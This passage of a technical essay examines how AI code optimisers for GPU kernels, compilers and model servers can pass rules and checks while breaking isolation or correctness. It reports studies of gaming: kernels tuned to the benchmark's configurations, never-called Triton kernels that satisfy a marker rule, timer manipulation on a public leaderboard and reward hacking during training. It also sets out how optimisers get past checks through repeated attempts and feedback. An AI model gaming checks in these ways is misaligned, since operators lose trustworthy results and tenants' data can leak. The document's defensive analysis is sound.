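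The table applies these approaches to the compiler examples:

| Change | Rules that preserve results | Rules that also preserve constant time | Constant-time check on the machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mask becomes a branch | Allowed | Blocked | Caught if someone marked the bit as secret |
| The compiler deletes the write that erases a key | Allowed | Allowed | Missed |
| Two equally long branches become unequal | Allowed | Allowed | Rejects the original too |

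Making the source file read-only stops the optimiser from making these changes in the source, but the machine code can still change. If the optimiser can change the compiler version, the optimisation level or the link-time settings, it can turn a mask into a branch or remove an erasure without editing the file. To protect the access-key comparison, the operator must also make the build settings read-only, or keep the compiled function and link it unchanged.

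Freezing machine code preserves the properties that depend only on that code, including those nobody has named. Freezing cannot protect a precaution in code that the optimiser is supposed to speed up, because the optimiser has to change that code. In such code, an unnamed property is reliably preserved only if it follows from something that the transformation rules preserve or that a check establishes.

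## How each approach holds up against a more capable optimiser

A more capable optimiser finds more speedups, but it also finds more gaps in the rules and checks that apply to it. It can break isolation without intending to, because exploiting a gap earns the same reward as finding a legitimate speedup. Keeping code locked can also sacrifice more speed as models improve, if better models could find large speedups in that code.

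### Rules an optimiser can obey and still defeat

An edit restriction often forbids a function by name, but a program may reach the same function indirectly, for instance through a permitted library that calls it. More generally, a rule about the text of the code may not limit what the code does. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives an example from a search for faster GPU kernels. The instructions for one cryptographic task prohibited the model from building configuration values into the kernel as constants. The winning kernel read the value while running, as required, and then branched to special code for the one value that the benchmark measured.

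Rules that require code to contain something can fail in the same way. AutoTriton, a model trained to write Triton kernels, received no reward in training for code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. Kernel* that code can satisfy this rule by declaring a kernel and never calling it. They found cheating in about 10 per cent of the released model's answers on the first level of KernelBench.

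An optimiser can also use an approved interface in ways the interface's designers didn't intend. If optimised serving code is allowed to record performance statistics and read them back, it could use them to store data between requests, including data from a tenant's prompt. A narrower interface, like those in AlphaEvolve's work on Borg and in Xe-Forge, gives an optimiser fewer ways to do this.

Finally, every step may have approval while nobody has reviewed the combination. ComPilot's nine loop transformations allow 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of ten, even before counting choices such as tile sizes. An induction covers all of them, but only for the property that the developers proved. A small example shows what can happen to other properties. Suppose a function computes stored results from a tenant's name and a prompt, and the list allows these two steps:

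1. Remove any input that does not affect a function's result.
2. Store a function's results and reuse them when the inputs are the same.

The first step alone stores nothing, and the second alone keeps tenants' data separate because the tenant's name is one of the inputs. If the optimiser applies the first and then the second, it creates a cache that all tenants share. An engineer could find this leak by reviewing all 81 ordered pairs of nine steps, but finding a leak that needs three steps would require reviewing 729 sequences.

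### Kernels tuned to the benchmark

A check can fail because the code behaves well only under test conditions. Gallego's study measured how often code was fast or correct only under those conditions, when nobody had asked for this. It used 22 tasks for Apple GPUs, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography, and three language models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model revised a kernel, and the harness measured it on a few configurations, such as particular array sizes, and kept the new version if it scored higher. After the search, the harness tested the winner on a configuration it had not used before.

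Of the 53 winners that were at least 5 per cent faster on the measured configurations, 16 (30 per cent) gave wrong results or fell short of that gain on the new one. Gallego traced each failure to a cause:

| Cause | Winners | Example: speed relative to the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the measured configuration | 9 | 8.14 times when measured, 0.90 times on the new configuration |
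| Errors in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5 times when measured, wrong results on the new configuration |
| A method that suited only the measured sizes or data | 3 | 6.87 times when measured, 1.02 times on new data |
| No room for improvement on the new configuration | 2 | 1.40 times when measured, 1.01 times on the new configuration |

Reading the code would have revealed many of these failures, because the kernels contained branches for particular configuration values. But some of the worst were hard to spot. One kernel had no new branch but ran at about a third of the original speed on the new configuration because the compiler ran out of registers. One of the kernels that gave wrong results contained a constant that was off by 5 in about 2³³.

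Three task descriptions had mentioned the hidden configuration by mistake, and in each case at least one model wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the mentions and ran the searches again, this code disappeared. On one task, the speed on the hidden configuration then fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the starting code. But hiding a configuration doesn't help if the model can guess it. One model wrote special code for a standard hash length without being told that the benchmark would use it.

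These results come from one type of chip and a single search for each combination of task and model, so the 30 per cent figure is rough. In one repeated search, the same failure returned through a different branch, and in another, the original speedup didn't recur.

An isolation test has the same weakness if the optimiser can learn or infer its configuration. Suppose a harness tests isolation with two users in a batch, while production batches contain 64. Computing a separate quantisation scale for each user adds little overhead with two users and more with 64. An optimiser could keep separate scales for small batches and use a shared one for large batches. The code would pass the isolation test and leak in production, without any attempt to deceive. Gallego advises testing on conditions that the model can neither look up nor guess. For a model server, the harness could draw the number of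 users and the lengths of their prompts at random after the search ends.

A faulty check can also accept bad code under every configuration. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that an output of all zeros passes KernelBench's correctness check on 4 of 60 first-level problems. An optimiser that tries more ideas is more likely to find such an error and has a strong incentive to exploit it, because writing zeros is fast.

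### Fewer detected hacks on a public leaderboard

KernelBot runs open competitions in which people and coding agents submit GPU kernels. The evaluation code is public, so participants can study it for weaknesses, and some submissions manipulated the timer or reported physically impossible speeds. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes KernelGuard, a defence they added to three live competitions for AMD hardware. It applies rules written by experts, rejects speeds beyond the hardware's limits, and uses a language model to look for other cheating. When the model flags a new trick with high confidence, KernelGuard turns the finding into an automatic rule that takes little compute to run.

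Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45 per cent) were known hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37 per cent) were. The whole period lasted 32 days.

This is a large fall, but it does not show how many hacks the defences missed. Let *h* be the share of submissions that are hacks, and *s* the share of those hacks that the defences detect. The detected rate is *h* × *s*, and very different values of *h* and *s* can give the same product. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that 5 per cent of submissions were hacks at the start:

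| Period | Hacks among submissions | Share of hacks detected | Detected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 69% | 3.45% |
| After, if participants cheated less | 0.54% | 69% | 0.37% |
| After, if participants hid their cheating better | 5% | 7.4% | 0.37% |

Both explanations may be partly true. Some participants probably stopped submitting tricks that KernelGuard rejected, which would be a real improvement. There was no comparison group, so the fall could also reflect changes in who took part or how far the competitions had progressed.

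To estimate how many hacks the defences missed, someone would have to examine a random sample of accepted submissions by other means. If an expert inspected 300 and found no hacks, the true rate would probably be below 1 per cent, since at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no hacks only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A rate of 1 per cent would still mean about 400 undetected hacks among the roughly 40,800 submissions accepted after the change.

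KernelGuard's limit on physically possible speeds would also do little to catch isolation failures. Unlike Wafer's garbage-reading kernel, a kernel that stops clearing its local memory might run only a few per cent faster, well within the hardware's limits.

### Hacking checks during training

Liu and colleagues trained Dr. Kernel, a model that writes kernels, using reinforcement learning with a built-in check that can reduce cheating before anyone uses the model. The training environment records which Triton kernels actually run. It runs each candidate in both training mode and inference mode, because some code had skipped the computation in one of them. If no Triton kernel runs, the candidate counts as incorrect and gets no reward.

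The model's progress stopped after about 50 training steps without the check. With the check, the share of cheating answers on KernelBench's second level fell from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. The share on the first level was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for AutoTriton.

The check tests only whether a kernel runs, so some of the model's answers passed it by using a Triton kernel for a trivial part of the task and leaving the rest to PyTorch. In one case, the new kernel accounted for 0.014 per cent of the GPU's running time. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation rather than cheating, and they added a reward for the share of running time that the new kernels cover. In a later example, the share was 86 per cent.

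The fall from 20 to 3 per cent has the same limitation as KernelGuard's count, because the check used in training also measured the result. An operator who trained an optimiser with an isolation check would face the same problem. The optimiser might learn to write isolated code, or to write leaky code that the check accepts. A second check, not used in training, could help distinguish these outcomes.

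### A thousand attempts at one check

Even a check that is almost always right becomes unreliable when an optimiser makes many attempts. If an insecure candidate passes with probability *p*, and the search produces *n* such candidates independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one insecure candidate passes | After 10 candidates | After 200 | After 1,000 |
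|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here *n* counts only insecure candidates. If a search makes 500 attempts and one in ten is insecure, *n* is 50. If each of those has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 22 per cent.

An optimiser's attempts to get past a check are not fully independent. If a consistent check rejects a leak once, it will reject the same leak every time, so 200 variations on one idea may amount to only a few separate attempts. But an optimiser that receives feedback can learn which changes get past the check.

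Gallego gives a formula for the effect of feedback on a measured score. Suppose the harness scores candidates on *N* configurations drawn at random, scores can differ by at most *B*, and the harness returns *k* bits of information in total. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's average score over all possible configurations is more than *r* below its measured score, where

*r* = *B* √(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2*N*).

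In a ten-round search that reveals only whether each candidate beat the current best, *k* is 10. With three configurations and β = 0.05, *r* is 1.33*B*, which is more than the full range of scores, so the formula gives no guarantee. Reducing *r* to 0.1*B* would take about 530 configurations. About 67,000 would be needed if the harness returned detailed speeds, as Gallego's did, and about 185 if it revealed nothing until the search was over. The formula holds for any search strategy, so it may be pessimistic about a particular model, but it gives a good reason to keep isolation test results from the optimiser.

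A sound check avoids the problem because *p* is zero, and so does a transformation class whose rules all have proofs. But this protection covers only the modelled property. If a checker's model of the GPU leaves out timing, a candidate with a timing leak can pass every time. The search may even favour such candidates, because the check rejects only the shortcuts it can detect. A checker based on a sound method can also have bugs in its code, and a long search gives the optimiser more chances to find one.

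### Speedups from unrestricted agents

NVIDIA's *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows what an agent can achieve when it may edit a kernel freely. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had a week to improve an attention kernel for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. It could read hardware manuals and the source code of FlashAttention-4, the latest FlashAttention kernel, and it decided for itself what to edit and when to test. It explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. The best ran up to 3.5 per cent faster than the kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, and up to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4, both of which engineers had spent months tuning by hand.

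Given what Gallego found, gains on the measured configurations might not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues therefore tried 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking, most of which the search had not measured. On average, the kernel was 10 per cent faster than cuDNN's and 3 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4. It was slower than cuDNN's in 12 of the 80 cases.

The most valuable single change would be hard to put on a list of permitted edits in advance. The kernel had a branch that skipped a rescaling step when it wasn't needed. The agent removed the branch so that the kernel always did the step, multiplying by 1 when no rescaling was needed. All the threads in a group then followed the same path, so the agent could replace a memory fence, an instruction that controls the order of memory accesses, with a lighter one. Together, the changes made the kernel 8.1 per cent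 faster when every token attends to every other. Because the branch depended on the data, removing it would also help against timing leaks, although the agent was working only for speed.

The lighter fence is safe only if the threads follow the same path. The search scored numerical correctness and speed but didn't separately check this condition, and a memory-ordering mistake might produce wrong results only rarely. Dependence analysis for ordinary loops doesn't cover this kind of change either.

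In a separate comparison, AVO's kernels were about 31 per cent faster than those from the best of three earlier search systems, given the same time. This result supports letting the agent choose how to work, but it isn't evidence about edit restrictions, because the earlier systems also let the model write new kernel code. ComPilot's transformation class did beat free rewriting, but that test used models from 2024 and early 2025.

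### The 2026 kernel contest

A contest at the 2026 MLSys conference gives a partly independent view. Teams wrote kernels for FlashInfer, a library used in model serving, and the organisers judged them on correctness and speed. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that the contest had 245 submissions and that their team won the full-agent category, in which the agent worked alone, for one type of attention. Humans did not write or edit any of the team's kernel code. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.71 times over FlashInfer's own kernel on another task. The best score in the agent-assisted category, in which people could help, was 1.68, according to results the organisers sent by email.

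Other entries give reasons for caution. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* reports that in Baidu's tests, kernels from agents working alone were 1.35 to 13.25 times slower than those from agents with human guidance. Two of the unguided kernels were also slower than FlashInfer's originals. Baidu's autonomous agents used a different search system from the winning team's, which may explain some of the difference. *Technical Report* (2026), an account of another entry, points out that the official scores for that type of attention compare kernels with a simple reference, not an optimised one. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a kernel would speed up a real server.

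### How much of the running time a kernel affects

Even a much faster kernel may do little to speed up a whole model. Agarwal and colleagues measured how seven models spend their running time. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, spent 80 to 86 per cent of their time in matrix multiplication and attention routines that experts had already tuned. They estimate that if those routines are left alone, generated kernels could realistically speed up a transformer by roughly 1 per cent. This is the best argument against the claim that restricting kernel edits sacrifices a lot of speed.

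The potential gain was larger for recommendation models, which choose products or videos to show. In one of these, replaceable kernels took 58.2 per cent of the running time. Generated kernels beat the originals on 41.7 per cent of the tasks, and when they did, they typically ran 1.552 times as fast, cutting the kernel's running time by about 36 per cent. Multiplying the three percentages gives the projected saving of 8.63 per cent for the whole model.

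AVO improved one of the routines that Agarwal and colleagues had left alone, but that doesn't change the result much. If attention takes 30 per cent of a model's running time, making it 3.5 per cent faster saves about 1 per cent overall. That can be worth a lot of money to a company with many GPUs, but it is less clear that it would justify weakening isolation.

Much larger gains may come from the serving software around the kernels. Kamahori and colleagues' next project, VibeServe, uses several agents to write a complete server for a particular model, machine and workload, including its scheduler, batching and cache management. They report that it matched vLLM and SGLang on a common, heavily optimised setup and ran 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on less common ones. This is the best argument against a file list, because a list that locked the scheduler and cache would rule out many of these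 changes. But isolation between tenants depends on the same code, and the published comparison measures speed, not isolation.

An operator running a popular model on standard hardware might therefore lose little of the speedup by locking this code, but one with an unusual setup could lose a lot. A fixed boundary around the server, such as Mirage's gateway or GIFT's trusted program, might keep more of it, as long as the boundary covered the relevant leaks.

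### Training code that ran 52 times as fast

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rough measure of how quickly optimisers are improving. The company gives each new Claude model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

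Anthropic warns that these are not speedups of real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is more informative, though it comes from the company's tests of its own products. It also doesn't show how much of the 52-fold gain came from ordinary improvements that a list of approved transformations would allow. If most of it did, a restricted optimiser would have improved almost as fast, but if the gain came mainly from redesigning the program, the speedup lost by using a fixed list is growing quickly.

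The trend affects security as well as speed. Models that can find a 52-fold speedup while still passing a fixed set of checks should also be better at finding programs that pass without having the properties the checks are meant to verify. The published averages don't show how often that happened.

### Pressure for exceptions

A fixed list of permitted edits can resist a more capable optimiser and still fail because people keep adding exceptions. An exception's benefit is usually easy to measure, such as an 8 per cent speedup. Its risk is harder to quantify, and the reviewer may know only that nobody has found a problem. Each request can look reasonable even if the list as a whole becomes unsafe. If every exception had an independent 2 per cent chance of allowing a leak, 50 exceptions would have a 64 per cent chance of allowing at least one.

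New hardware and new algorithms, such as FlashAttention, also make exceptions hard to refuse, but an exception could introduce bugs. For example, AVO replaced a blocking memory fence with a lighter one. Experts might confirm that this was safe in one kernel and add it to the list of allowed edits. If the entry omitted the condition that all threads follow the same path, the optimiser could later apply the edit where it causes a data race.

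A policy for granting exceptions can reduce this risk. If developers must prove that each new transformation preserves the required property before adding it, the earlier proofs remain valid and the induction still works, so a list of 100 proven rules is as reliable for that property as a list of nine. If reviewers approve rules by judgement alone, they have to consider how the rules combine, and growing the list from nine to 100 raises the number of ordered pairs from 81 to 10,000. File lists are harder to extend safely, because each newly unlocked file changes what the remaining fixed code can guarantee.

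Reviewers may also struggle to keep up. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code. According to the company's own analysis, an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Such a review is useful as an extra defence, but it would have missed most of those bugs, so it should not have the power to approve exceptions on its own.

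### Whether proofs can keep pace

Language models that write proofs could let verification keep pace with more capable optimisers. ProofWright and LARK already use them for GPU kernels, and the models that produce faster code may also produce better proofs about it. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of proving that a secure kernel is secure on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts. Failed attempts use computing time but never get a false proof past a sound checker, so the prover can even be the model that optimised the code.

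Dr. Kernel changed what its model wrote by changing what earned a reward. Similarly, a model rewarded only for fast code with a valid proof might learn to avoid designs that are hard to prove. This would act like a restriction on the code's form, but one learned in training rather than chosen by an engineer. Nobody has yet shown that this works for isolation.

Proof-writing models would also help operators who prefer edit restrictions. A model that discovers a new transformation could submit a proof with it, so the list of permitted edits could grow without waiting for a specialist. Changes that don't follow any general rule would still need proofs about individual kernels.

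A better prover doesn't help if it proves the wrong property. When a proof keeps failing, it is often easier to weaken the property, for instance by adding a condition that production traffic doesn't meet, than to fix the code. The operator therefore has to make the property and its assumptions read-only, as kernel benchmarks protect their test scripts. Someone also has to write the property. LARK's users can take theirs from a PyTorch reference, but a server has no comparable reference for what each tenant may observe.

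Researchers have begun to treat part of that question as a requirement for generated kernels. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) concerns batch invariance, the property that a request gets the same result whatever other requests share its batch. This property covers the values in an answer but not the response time. To control response times on a busy server, operators still depend on measurements or on a fixed boundary, and a model that was better at writing proofs would not remove the noise from those measurements.
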